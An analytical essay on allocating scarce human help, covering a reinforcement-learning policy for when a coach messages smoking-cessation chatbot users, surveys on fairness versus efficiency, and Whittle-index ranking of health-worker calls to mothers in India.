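Each session earns a reward between 0 and 1, based on reported effort. No effort earns 0, average effort earns 0.5 and maximum effort earns 1, and the reward rises linearly between these points. Because the average of 5.74 is closer to the top of the scale than to the bottom, each point of effort adds 0.117 above the average but only 0.087 below it. Moving one person from 7 to 8 therefore counts about a third more than moving another from 3 to 4. This gives extra weight to people who are already trying hard, which is the opposite of giving priority to the worst-off.

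From the trial data, Albers and colleagues estimated the expected reward in each state with and without a message, and the chance of moving from each state to every other. They multiplied rewards by 0.85 for each session of delay, so a reward two sessions later counts for 0.72 of an immediate one. Finally, they subtracted a cost *c* for every message. If *a* is 1 when the coach writes and 0 when she does not, the long-run value of that choice for a person in state *s* is:

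*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *ca* + 0.85 Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*)

Here *R* is the expected reward, *T* is the chance of moving to state *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of that state if the coach makes the best choices from then on. The sum runs over all 12 states. The coach should write whenever *Q*(*s*, 1) is larger than *Q*(*s*, 0).

Suppose a message raises someone's expected reward in the next session by 0.02. It also makes them ten percentage points more likely to move to a state worth 0.5 more in the long run. The delayed gain is 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.5, or about 0.04, so the message is worth about 0.06 in total. The coach should send it if *c* is 0.05 but not if it is 0.07.

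### How many messages are worth sending

Albers and colleagues first set the cost to zero and simulated 100 steps, each standing for one activity, under four policies.

| Policy | Average effort after 100 steps | Gain over never writing |
|---|---|---|
| Never write | 6.32 | none |
| Write half the time | 6.68 | 0.36 |
| Always write | 6.97 | 0.65 |
| Write only where the model predicts a long-run gain | 7.08 | 0.76 |

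The simulated users end up above the trial average of 5.74 even if nobody writes to them, so the messages account for only part of the improvement. The gains also build up slowly. After one step, effort is about 0.2 points higher under always writing than under never writing, and no real user of Kai had more than five sessions.

The model also doesn't track earlier messages, so it predicts the same effect for a tenth message as for the first if the person is in the same state. The trial found little sign that repeated messages helped, so the figure for always writing is probably too high.

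In two of the 12 states, the best policy is not to send a message, even when sending one carries no penalty. People in both states consider it very important to prepare for quitting, but have either low confidence or low appreciation of feedback. This fits the idea that support can put off people who are already motivated, but the evidence is thin. If the samples were spread evenly, each state would have about 39 of the 465 with a message and about 155 without. Reported effort varied so much that the averages of two groups of those sizes would typically differ by about half a point through chance alone. Some states had even less data. *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation* (Albers, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that the model used the overall average effort where there were fewer than ten samples.

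Albers and colleagues tested the policy in the same model they used to find it. Because the policy takes the better-looking option in every state, its result will also benefit from estimates that are too high by chance. Its lead of 0.11 points over a policy of always writing is too small to rely on.

The finding that a coach can write far less often is more useful. As *c* rises, she stops writing in the states where a message helps least. This resembles the cut-off Liu and colleagues describe for one-time help, except that the benefit now includes the effect on later sessions. She writes to people in ten states when *c* is 0, five when it is 0.07 and none when it is 0.18. She can drop about half of all messages with little loss in people's effort. Effort falls more sharply between 0.07 and 0.09, because she stops writing to people with high importance, confidence and appreciation.

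When coaches can send very few messages, they go to people who are confident but do not think preparing to quit is especially important. Albers and colleagues suggest that a message makes preparing seem more important to these people. On this account, it is efficient for very scarce coaches to persuade people who already believe they can prepare.

Other reasonable modelling choices lead to a different answer. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Determine When to Provide Human Support*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by two of the researchers, Li (2024) used nearly the same samples but gave equal weight to effort and to people's stated likelihood of returning. Li's model had nine states based on confidence and appreciation, and a large penalty for each message. Under its best policy, a coach writes only to people with high appreciation and low confidence. The two models differ in their states,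 rewards and penalties, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. But they draw on the same trial and give opposite answers about whether a scarce coach should help people with high or low confidence, and neither answer is secure enough to build a service on.

### A coach who can reach about a third of her users

To compare efficiency with other principles, Albers and colleagues simulated a service in which the coach can write to about 58 of her 166 users a day, or 35%. Each user can have up to nine sessions but has a 15% chance of dropping out after each one, and new users replace those who leave. Messages don't change the chance of dropping out, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from keeping people in the programme. A penalty of 0.07 for messaging reduces the number of messages to what the coach can manage.

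Under the policy based only on benefit, about 80% of messages go to the users who would gain most. They tend to be people who want to hear from a coach and would put in a lot of effort even without a message. The reward formula may contribute to this, but Albers and colleagues attribute it to a pattern in the data. People who were putting in little effort were less likely to benefit from a message or to want one. The four students preparing for an exam showed the same pattern, with the two worst-placed gaining least from a tutor.

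Struggling users who benefit little from these messages may still benefit from another kind of help. The coaches wrote a few sentences of encouragement and advice, which may suit someone who is confident and slightly distracted better than someone who doesn't understand how the programme works. Albers and colleagues suggest studying other kinds of support, including help that deepens the skills taught in an activity. Different support could change which users benefit most.

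Albers and colleagues then added rewards for following other principles. The coach gets extra reward for messaging people who have waited longest since their last message, are expected to put in the least effort without one, appreciate messages most, or have high personal priority. Priority stands for characteristics such as youth or usefulness to society, and the simulation assigns it at random. Each extra reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights come from a survey of the participants. The researchers adjusted the penalty for sending a message each time so that about 35% of users still heard from the coach. The policies therefore differ mainly in who gets messages.

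Each addition moved messages towards the people it was meant to favour, but sometimes took many away from others. Writing to the people expected to make the least effort meant writing to far fewer of those who would benefit most or who wanted messages. Policies based on benefit or on people's wishes, in turn, served the least engaged people badly. A coach who prioritises the worst-off in this service therefore loses some efficiency and writes to more people who would rather be left alone.

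The people who want a message are also often not the ones who would benefit most. When a reward for appreciation was added, the share of messages going to the people who would gain most fell from about 80% to about 50%. People who want a message are more likely than others to benefit, but many of them, like Charlie, would gain little, and many people who would gain a lot are less keen to get one.

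Two principles with equal weights could have very unequal influence on who gets a message. In the model without extra rewards, a cost of 0.18 is enough to stop every message, so no message can be worth more than that in future effort. An extra reward, by contrast, can differ by one point between users. A service that sets its weights at, say, 70% benefit and 30% need should check who hears from the coach before assuming that it has struck that balance.

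Equal shares might reduce efficiency less than these simulations imply. If the delayed effect is real, most of it comes from having had any message at all, and Albers and colleagues conclude that a coach should probably check in with everyone at least once. In their simulation, with a 15% dropout rate and a limit of nine sessions, the average user stays for about 5.1 sessions, so on a typical day about 32 of the 166 users would have just finished their first. The coach could write to all 32 and have 26 messages left for other users. Maximising effort in the model could not produce this policy, because the part that predicts effort cannot represent whether a message is a person's first.

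### Waiting for people to ask

Offering support only on request needs no model, but it misses people who would benefit and do not ask. The simulations suggest that some of them have low appreciation for messages, because when messages are free, the best policy is to write to people in at least four of the six low-appreciation states. "Low" includes people who would be fairly pleased to hear from a coach, so these are probably users who would never think of requesting a message but would do a little more after getting one, rather than people with strong objections. Support on request would probably miss the least engaged users too, since people who were putting in little effort often did not want feedback. Requests are therefore likely to come more from people who are doing well. Giving everyone the same right to ask can look like equal treatment, but here it would favor the same kind of users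 as the efficient policy. It would also be less efficient than that policy if the people who ask are roughly those with the highest appreciation.

That last condition is a guess. Nobody in the trial could request a message, and saying you would welcome one takes less effort than asking for it. People may ask because they are stuck, in which case the coach can learn something about need from a request that they can't learn from a question about appreciation. A trial in which some users could ask for support would show how many did, and whether they gained more than people the coach contacted unprompted.

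Contacting people unprompted also has drawbacks. For about 18% of the messages in the trial, the participant didn't click the link confirming they had read the message. Some of these people may have read it and ignored the link, but coaches probably spent some of their time on messages that nobody opened. Albers also reports that 25 people dropped out during the first session instead of writing an introduction for the coach. They may have disliked the writing task more than the prospect of a human reader. But people who strongly object to human contact may have left before the trial could measure how a message affected them, which would make unprompted messages look safer than they are.

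Offering every user support, with an easy way to decline, would avoid some of these problems. It would still miss people who are struggling and don't reply, so the coach might set aside some messages for them.

### Effort is not quitting

The trial measured how hard people said they had worked on preparing to quit, not whether they quit. Albers and colleagues call for a trial within a full programme to find out whether people who report more effort are more likely to quit. They may not be, because someone can put a lot of effort into visualising a future without cigarettes and still smoke, or skip the activities and quit anyway.

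Part of the 0.39 points could also reflect a change in what participants reported rather than in how much effort they made. They knew that a coach might read their descriptions of how an activity had gone, and after a friendly message from a real person, some may have been reluctant to admit that they had done nothing. Measures that don't depend on self-reports, such as breath tests for smoking, would avoid this problem.

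Payment affects the results in a way that is hard to predict. Participants earned at least the equivalent of £6 an hour for their sessions, whatever effort they reported, and may have felt obliged to do the activities. That could leave less for a coach to improve, so a coach's messages might have more effect in an unpaid service. But an unpaid service would also lose more people, and those who stayed might be the ones who least needed a coach. When Albers and colleagues replaced effort as the reward with the stated likelihood of returning to an unpaid programme, the best policy sent messages in fewer and different states. The choice of outcome therefore changes who gets help, even without an added principle of fairness.

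The participants were also younger and better educated than many smokers, with an average age of 36 and about 56% holding a university degree. Albers and colleagues think older and less educated people might need more support, especially if they find health apps difficult to use. An allocation policy trained on this sample could easily pass over these people, because the sample would provide little evidence about what a coach can do for them.

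The simulations also represent each principle with a proxy that is easier to measure. The worst-off are the people expected to put in the least effort without a message, though someone who makes little effort may be a light smoker with less to lose. Equal treatment favors people who have waited a long time since their last message, regardless of how many they have received in total. Albers and colleagues acknowledge that such choices have ethical consequences, and cite research on a health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of their need. The conflict they found is therefore between particular measures in one group of smokers. Giving priority to the worst-off might conflict less with efficiency if it meant helping people with the most severe addiction, but the study did not test this.

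Only a trial that assigns users to different allocation policies could settle how much these choices matter. Albers and colleagues call for one, but none appears to have followed. *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, published in October 2025, comes from the same research group, but it focuses on choosing which activity a chatbot should suggest. A trial could start by comparing the 12-state model with a simple policy that gives everyone one early message and assigns the remaining messages by lottery. If the simple policy helped people quit about as well, a service would have little reason to collect the extra data or to explain to some users why they never hear from the coach.

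## What users and the public say about who should get help

After the smoking-cessation trial, participants said how the chatbot should decide who hears from a human coach when there is not enough time for everyone. They answered first in their own words and then by dividing 100 points among 11 principles. In their own words, most wanted the coach to help people who were struggling. But they seem to have favoured a different rule when dividing points, giving the largest share to helping people who would benefit most.

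### Two answers from the same smokers

In *Virtual Coaching for Smoking Cessation*, a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, Labunskis (2024) sorted the written answers into four themes and gave each answer one code. The percentages and p-values imply about 320 usable answers. Some participants had misunderstood the question or had no opinion. Albers and colleagues analysed the points that 449 participants assigned and grouped the 11 principles into five categories.

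| Who should come first | Written answers | Points | Principles on the list | Points from an even split | Points per principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who would benefit most | 13.75% | 30.82 | 2 | 18.18 | 15.41 |
| The worst-off | 63.75% | 25.34 | 2 | 18.18 | 12.67 |
| Everyone equally | 11.25% | 22.18 | 3 | 27.27 | 7.39 |
| People with personal priority, such as the young | no theme | 13.04 | 3 | 27.27 | 4.35 |
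| Those who appreciate help most | 11.25% | 8.62 | 1 | 9.09 | 8.62 |

The categories contain different numbers of principles, which affects their totals. A participant who split the points evenly would give each principle about 9.09. Equal shares would then get 27.27 points, because the list had three versions of it: choosing at random, choosing whoever had waited longest, and choosing whoever had received the fewest messages. Participants gave it only 22.18. Benefit got 1.7 times as many points as an even split would have given it, and the worst-off got 1.4 times as many.

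Whether to correct for this depends on how people filled in the form. Someone who set aside 20 points for equal treatment and then divided them among its three versions would have given it 20 points however many versions there were, while someone who judged each line separately would have given more to a category with more lines. Nobody can tell from the totals which approach was more common, so the ranking of equal shares against appreciation is uncertain. But benefit and priority to the worst-off had two principles each, so the number of principles can't explain why those two changed places.

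A better explanation is that points can be divided among several principles, while a single code can record only one. One participant, for example, wanted the coach to start with people who needed the most help but also to write to everyone at least once, which combines priority to the worst-off with equal shares.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people would give 40 points to the worst-off and 35 to benefit. The other 40 would give 5 points to the worst-off, 25 to benefit and the rest to equal shares. If we count only each person's favourite, 60% choose the worst-off and nobody chooses benefit. But on average, benefit gets 31 points and the worst-off get 26, close to the real figures. The same group could therefore produce both results, although only comparing each person's two answers could confirm that this happened.

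The list also suggested ideas that few people would have had on their own. Labunskis did not study helping the youngest first because too few participants mentioned it, yet the category that includes it received 13.04 points. Benefit may also have received more points because it was listed. Judging benefit requires comparing how someone would do with and without a message, and people who answer in their own words may think first of who is doing badly.

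### What counts as struggling

Labunskis had a second person code the answers independently, after practising on 22 of them together. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, which statisticians usually call substantial (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But agreement was higher on equal treatment (0.83) and increasing chances of success (0.82) than on struggling the most (0.64) and lacking motivation (0.63), which both belong to the most popular theme. That theme's 63.75% is therefore less precise than it looks, though coding errors are unlikely to explain such a large lead.

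The theme is also broad. It includes people who lack motivation, fall behind on their activities or write something worrying to the chatbot, and a coach could not serve all of them first. The benefit theme includes answers that favoured people who really wanted to quit or were most engaged, but judging by the model of the smokers, these people don't necessarily gain most from a message. Some of the 13.75% may have wanted to reward commitment rather than maximise benefit.

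People who want the coach to help those who struggle may assume that those users would also gain most. Judging by how they allocated their points, many of them seem not to have seen a conflict between the two aims. Participants whose written answers favoured people who struggle gave more points than others to the worst-off (*r* = 0.28) and fewer to appreciation (*r* = −0.21), but about the same number to benefit (*r* = −0.01). Those who wrote in favour of equal treatment, however, gave fewer points to benefit (*r* = −0.17).

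Labunskis also expects that prioritising people who struggle could raise success rates. In the trial, people who were putting in little effort tended to gain less from a message, which suggests the opposite, but participants had no way of knowing this. A better question would have included this information, for example by asking whether a coach should add one point of effort for someone who is struggling or two points for someone who is doing well.

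### Do people choose the rule that suits them?

Participants might also have favoured rules that would bring them more messages. To check this, Labunskis compared the written answers with participants' ratings of how they would view a message from a coach. People who felt more positive about messages were slightly more likely to favour equal treatment (*r* = 0.136) and slightly less likely to favour giving messages to those who appreciate them most (*r* = −0.164).

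Self-interest explains only part of this pattern. Equal treatment guarantees some messages to people who want them, but a rule that favours those who appreciate messages would give them even more, and they were less likely to choose it. Self-interest better explains why people who did not want messages would choose that rule, since the coach would then write to someone else.

Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in who chose each rule. Labunskis tested eight correlations of this kind, and only the one with appreciation would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The four tests that used people's stated likelihood of leaving an unpaid programme found no correlation.

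Nonresponse is a bigger concern than self-interest. Of the 852 people who started the first session, 403 did not give their preferences at the end. Some may have left because they were struggling, or because they disliked the idea of a human reading their messages. A service that surveys only people who finish would leave out both groups when setting its rule for who gets help.

### Surveys that put a price on equity

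Dividing points shows what people value, but not how much they would give up for it. If someone gives 25 points to the worst-off and 31 to benefit, we still don't know whether they think one struggling user's gain is worth two other users' gains. Researchers in the United States have asked about such trade-offs more directly, by showing people what each choice would achieve. Their surveys concern advertising and transport rather than human attention, and they compare shares between groups rather than help for the worst-off individuals. But people face the same kind of choice in both cases, because a fixed budget can help more people in total or spread help more evenly.

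*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) examines GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. The service finds applicants through Google advertisements, and reaching Spanish speakers costs more. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but under the default budget, Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants who came through the advertisements.

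The researchers ran advertisements in English and Spanish to measure how raising the share of Spanish speakers would affect the total number of people brought in. In one experiment, they estimated that spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements would bring in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements would bring in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers, reducing the total from 39 to 20. Splitting the budget would give results in between. By these estimates, raising the Spanish-speaking share to 23% would reduce the total to about 31.

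They then surveyed Democrats and Republicans, 1,532 of whom passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each respondent compared every pair of six possible results. In one version of the survey, reaching one Spanish-speaking applicant cost as much as reaching three English-speaking applicants, and in another it cost as much as reaching six. Three more versions used invented costs, so the main findings are based on the 626 people who saw one of the two realistic versions.

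| Share who most preferred the largest total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| One Spanish speaker costs as much as three English speakers | 26% | 46% |
| One Spanish speaker costs as much as six English speakers | 27% | 48% |

These estimates, which the researchers adjusted to match the US population, suggest that most people would accept a smaller total to reach more Spanish speakers. Support is clear among Democrats. Each version included only about 150 Republicans, so the true share of Republicans who would accept this could easily be above half.

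Doubling the relative cost barely changed the answers, which would be odd if people were weighing costs against benefits. The survey told respondents that 23% of people below the poverty line spoke Spanish, and outcomes near that figure were popular, especially among Democrats. Many respondents may have treated 23% as the fair share and paid little attention to the cost.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans about the simulated court rides, in which giving Black residents half the rides reduced the number of extra people who got to court from 730 to 710. Only 19% chose the option that got the most people to court, though with a sample this small, the true figure could be about 13% to 25%. The most popular option gave Black residents half the rides, matching their share of the population. The average choice was to give them 55% of the rides, because many people wanted to give them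 more than half.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, ran a similar poll of 136 people and found the same willingness to give up some efficiency. Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black residents on average, but opinions varied widely within each party. The paper also describes a way to turn such choices into an allocation policy. In simplified form, each possible allocation gets a score:

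score = total benefit − *λ* × gap between groups

The number *λ* is how much total benefit a person would give up to narrow the gap by one unit. If we measure the gap as the distance from an equal share of rides, the efficient option has a gap of 20 percentage points and scores 730 − 20*λ*. The equal option has no gap and scores 710. So anyone who prefers the equal option has a *λ* above 1, which means they would give up more than one court appearance to narrow the gap by one percentage point.

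Equity reduced the total much less in the court example than in the food-assistance one. Giving Black residents half the rides would lower the court total by under 3%, whereas giving Spanish speakers a share that matched their share of the poor would lower the food-assistance total by about 20%. For each percentage point of change in the groups' shares, the food-assistance programme would lose about ten times as large a proportion of its total. This may be one reason fewer people chose the efficient option in the court poll, but the polls also used different questions, groups and samples.

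### Where support for equity weakens

The food-assistance survey also contains evidence against its main finding. Koenecke and colleagues asked the same respondents whether they would rather recruit one Spanish-speaking applicant or several English-speaking applicants (three or six, depending on the version). Majorities in both parties chose the English-speaking applicants.

Koenecke and colleagues argue that this question does not capture what people care about. Someone who put a fixed value on each applicant from each group would always prefer either the largest total or the most Spanish speakers, but many respondents preferred something in between. They may have wanted enough Spanish speakers for the programme to be fair, without thinking that each one mattered more than several English speakers.

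The trade-offs also differed in size. When the whole budget moves from English to Spanish advertisements, the programme loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, a ratio of about three to one. In the corresponding question about individuals, the ratio was six to one. Some people might accept the first trade-off and refuse the second without contradicting themselves.

A coaching service could get conflicting advice in the same way. Its users might agree that a third of messages should go to people who are struggling, and still say that a coach should help three people instead of one whenever she has to choose. Since an allocation policy applies to thousands of choices, asking about overall shares is a better guide. But people should also see some of the individual choices the policy would produce, in case they find them unacceptable.

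Support also depends on who would benefit. When Koenecke and colleagues reversed the costs, making English speakers more expensive to reach, Republicans were still the group most likely to want to reach as many English speakers as possible. Some of the apparent support for efficiency was therefore a preference for English speakers. Support for other measures that favour disadvantaged groups was much lower in the same survey. Only 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported affirmative action in the workplace. People who support distributing advertising more fairly may not support doing the same with something they are competing for themselves.

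Results on one kind of help may not apply to another. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) asked 747 online workers to choose repeatedly between two invented people who needed a service. Respondents considered it fair to take someone's upbringing into account when allocating affordable housing, but not when allocating a COVID medication. They favoured older people for palliative care and younger people for life-saving resources. Democrats also gave more to fellow Democrats. Changes in wording, such as whether the question mentioned fairness, rarely affected their choices. The food-assistance survey changed the options as well as the wording, so the two results don't contradict each other.

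Surveys about health care are equally mixed. Labunskis cites one in which 51% of people preferred to treat the most severely ill first and 31% preferred equality, and another in which equal priority was the most popular choice, at 45%. Official guidelines can differ from both preferences. According to a comparison Labunskis cites, intensive-care guidelines in several countries mainly aim to save as many lives as possible, and give little or no priority to patients just for being the most ill.

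### When the people affected disagree with everyone else

In most public services, the people who depend on the help are a minority, so a representative survey will mostly reflect the views of everyone else. This does no harm if the two groups agree, as they seemed to in the food-assistance survey, where people who had received food assistance made similar choices to those who had not. Hispanic Spanish speakers also made similar choices to other respondents. Koenecke and colleagues do not consider this conclusive. They could not afford a Spanish-language survey aimed at recipients, so all the Spanish speakers they heard from could read an English questionnaire.

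Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, found a clearer difference when they asked whether welfare claims should be decided by a public servant or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. That question concerns how much human attention each claim should get rather than which claimants should get it.

Across three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, claimants found the faster program less appealing than others did. In the first study, 987 Americans rated 36 combinations of speed and accuracy on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Claimants' ratings averaged 5.9 points lower than other participants'. About 20% of the sample were claimants, so the whole sample's average would be about 4.7 points from the claimants' average and 1.2 points from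 everyone else's.

Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 6.4 points, more than the gap between the two groups. In the British study, Dong and colleagues paid people for accurate guesses, and non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were right on average. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon guessed no more accurately than the rest.

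A difference of about six points on a 100-point scale is modest, and it doesn't mean claimants always reject the program. But it is a reason to ask claimants directly instead of asking other people to imagine their position. The two groups may disagree more when the decision affects how they themselves are treated. A wrongful rejection would harm claimants directly, whereas people who already receive food assistance would lose little from a change in how the programme advertises.

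### What a survey can settle

Some disagreements about allocation are factual, such as whether people who struggle gain most from a message, and a vote can't resolve them. Once the likely results are known, choosing between them depends on values, and users have a strong claim to take part because they will bear the consequences.

Taurek's argument for following a policy that everyone could have accepted beforehand depends on people not yet knowing whether they will gain or lose, but the smokers answered after the programme, when they knew whether they had struggled and whether they had wanted messages. A service could ask new users when they sign up, which would also include people who later drop out. New users know less about what a message from a coach is like, so it would make sense to ask them again later to see whether their views have changed.

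Even a well-informed majority should not decide everything. Users who mostly speak English could vote for a rule that leaves Spanish speakers without a coach, and the choices Republicans made when the costs were reversed suggest that they might. If every user has an equal claim to some help, as subscribers who pay the same fee seem to, a majority vote does not remove that claim. The majority also should not be able to impose messages on people like Bob, who have said they don't want them. *Learning to Be Fair* notes that US law sometimes forbids organisations to aim for equal results across protected groups, even if most people support that aim.

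When users disagree, averaging their answers can produce a rule that nobody chose. In the court poll, the average was 55% of rides for Black residents, but the most common choice was 50%. If the options lie on a single line, and people like each option less the further it is from their favourite, the middle person's favourite would beat any alternative in a vote. This isn't guaranteed when people weigh five principles at once. A service could still report each group's views separately before combining them, so that everyone can see whose preferences it is overriding.

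Albers and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary team could choose among the allocations that are best under different weights and explain its reasons to users, rather than treating the smokers' average weights as a recommendation. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues likewise describe stated preferences as only one input into a policy decision. GetCalFresh has gone further and changed its advertising budget to make the share of Spanish speakers roughly match their share of people below the poverty line.

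Following the smokers' weights would move messages away from the people who benefit most. A designer should first estimate how much total benefit the service would lose. If the loss is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, as it may well be with effects as small as those in the smoking trial, there is little reason to overrule users. If the loss is large, users should see the figure and have a chance to reconsider, because many may not have realised that their rule would reduce the total benefit.

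The designer can also look for a way to give users most of what they want while losing less efficiency. In the tutoring example, giving extra weight to the gains of the worst-off got a session to the student with the lowest chance of passing, and it lost much less efficiency than strictly serving the worst-off first. The participant who wanted the coach to help the neediest first but write to everyone at least once may have found a similar compromise, since the first message seemed to produce most of the benefit in the trial.

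## Health workers' calls to mothers in India

Researchers in India have compared allocation policies on thousands of real users, where the scarce resource was health workers' phone calls rather than the smoking coach's messages. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers through a programme called mMitra. Each woman gets a weekly message of a minute or two, suited to the stage of her pregnancy or her baby's age, until the baby is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the five-year project by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026).

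Google Research's *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (2022) describes a strong correlation between listening regularly to the messages and better outcomes, including a 36% rise in the number of women who knew why iron tablets matter. But about 40% of women gradually stopped listening. Health workers can phone them to explain why the messages are useful, answer questions and sort out practical problems.

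There are far too few health workers to phone everyone. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts enrolment at 200,000 women at any one time and capacity at 1,000 calls a week. A woman who joins early in pregnancy and stays to the end of the programme is enrolled for about 85 weeks. Even if every woman stayed that long and nobody got a second call, the health workers would reach only about 43% of them.

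Women can also request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up, but few do. In a seven-week trial in 2021, each group of about 7,700 women made fewer than about 160 requests, although more than half were not listening when the trial began. Calling only the women who asked would have missed nearly all of those who were not listening.

From April 2022, a system called SAHELI drew up the list of women to phone. The name means "female friend" in Hindi and stands for System for Allocating Healthcare-resources Efficiently under Limited Interventions. At the start of each week, SAHELI ranked women by how much a call was likely to increase their listening, and a mobile app divided the highest-ranked women among the health workers. The system had served more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025.

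### Women whose listening changes on its own

SAHELI treats the choice of whom to phone as a restless bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler chooses among machines with different odds, and each machine stays the same until someone pulls its arm. In a restless bandit problem, the machines keep changing whether or not anyone plays them. SAHELI models each woman as an arm and a call to her as a pull.

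A woman is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. She may start or stop listening without a call, but a call changes the chance of either. The model gives each woman four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The reward is 1 for each week a woman is engaged and 0 for each week she isn't. The planner wants as much reward as possible over time but can make at most *K* calls a week.

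A planner cannot find the exact best policy for a programme of this size, because that would mean considering every combination of engaged and unengaged women. With 7,668 women, the number of combinations has more than 2,300 digits. In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in which the planner considers one person at a time.

Each week, the planner phones the *K* women with the highest Whittle indices. To define a woman's index, suppose the planner received a subsidy for every week in which she did not get a call. The planner would give up a tiny subsidy to make a useful call, but would skip the call if the subsidy were large enough. The Whittle index is the subsidy at which the planner is indifferent between calling and not calling. It depends on the woman's current state, so it can change from week to week.

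The subsidy serves the same purpose as the cost per message in the smoking-cessation model, except that Whittle's method finds the break-even subsidy for each woman and then ranks the women by it.

For a woman who is not engaged, the index has a simple form as long as a call does more for her now than it would if she were listening. Let *u* be her chance of listening next week without a call, *h* her chance with one, and *e* the chance that she would keep listening for another week, without a call, once she had started. Let *δ* be the discount on each week of delay. First we need *D*, the long-run value of her listening this week rather than not. It is worth 1 now, and it also raises her chance of listening next week from *u* to *e*, which is worth *D* again at a discount. So *D* = 1 + *δ*(*e* − *u*)*D*, which gives *D* = 1 / (1 − *δ*(*e* − *u*)). A call raises her chance of listening next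 week by *h* − *u*, so the break-even subsidy is:

index = *δ*(*h* − *u*) / (1 − *δ*(*e* − *u*))

Take three invented women who have all stopped listening, one available call, and a discount of 0.9.

| Woman | Chance without a call (*u*) | Chance with a call (*h*) | Chance of continuing (*e*) | Gain next week | Value of listening (*D*) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.57 | 0.96 |
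| Bina | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Chitra | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.41 | 0.11 |

A planner who looked only one week ahead would phone Bina, who gains most in that week. But Bina drifts in and out of listening and would probably return soon without a call. Asha will probably stay away unless someone phones her, and will probably keep listening if she starts, so a call to her is worth more than twice as much as a call to Bina. A planner who gave priority to the worst-off would phone Chitra, who is least likely to return on her own but gains little from a call.

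Suppose Asha gets the call and starts listening. If another call would raise her chance of continuing only from 0.90 to 0.92, her index falls to about 0.03, and Bina now has the highest index. With three women, Chitra may get a call in a week when the other two are listening. With thousands, someone will nearly always rank ahead of her, and waiting does not raise her index, whereas in a queue it would move her up.

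Planning beyond the next week matters more when many women, like Asha, are unlikely to return to listening without a call. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) put about 48% of the women in the 2021 trial in this group, meaning that their chance of returning without a call in a given week was below 20%. In simulations that mixed such women with others who return on their own, choosing whom to call so as to maximise the next week's listening could do worse than choosing at random.

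Nobody knows a woman's four probabilities in advance, and she isn't enrolled long enough to learn them by calling her repeatedly. Mate and colleagues instead estimated them from the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled in 2020. They sorted them into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls, then trained a model to assign new women to a cluster using registration details such as age, education, income and who owned the phone. Women in the same cluster and state share one index, so a woman's place in the ranking depends on how similar women behaved before her. A few clusters lacked records of calls, so the researchers used a rule of thumb to estimate a call's effect there.

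### The ranking against a rota

The 2021 trial randomly divided 23,003 newly registered women into three groups. In the first, health workers phoned only women who asked for a call. In the second, they phoned about 225 women a week in order of enrolment, as charities like ARMMAN often do. In the third, they phoned the same number but chose the women with the highest Whittle index. The health workers did not know which group a woman was in. After seven weeks, they had phoned about 20% of the women in each of the second and third groups.

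Mate and colleagues measured success by engagement drops. They compared the number of engaged women each week with the number at the start and added up the shortfalls over the seven weeks. If the number was one lower for three weeks, that counted as three drops.

| Group | Engaged at the start | Drops over seven weeks | Drops prevented | Average engaged per week afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
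| No calls | 3,661 | 1,944 | – | 3,383 |
| Rota | 3,647 | 1,843 | 101 | 3,384 |
| Whittle index | 3,571 | 1,322 | 622 | 3,382 |

The ranking cut engagement drops by 32.0% compared with no calls, a difference that would be fairly unusual if the calls had no effect (*p* = 0.044). It cut them by 28.3% compared with the rota, though the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.098). Mate and colleagues call both results significant, using a threshold of 0.1 for the comparison with the rota. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, the trial did not establish that the ranking was better than a rota. The trial also did not show that the rota was better than no calls (*p* = 0.740).

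The last column is another reason for caution. It follows from the other figures if the drops cover all seven weeks, and it shows that the three groups had almost exactly the same average number of engaged women after the start. The ranking group did better on drops because it began with 90 fewer engaged women than the group without calls and then caught up. Over seven weeks, that starting difference of 90 women amounts to 630 woman-weeks, about the same as the 622 drops prevented.

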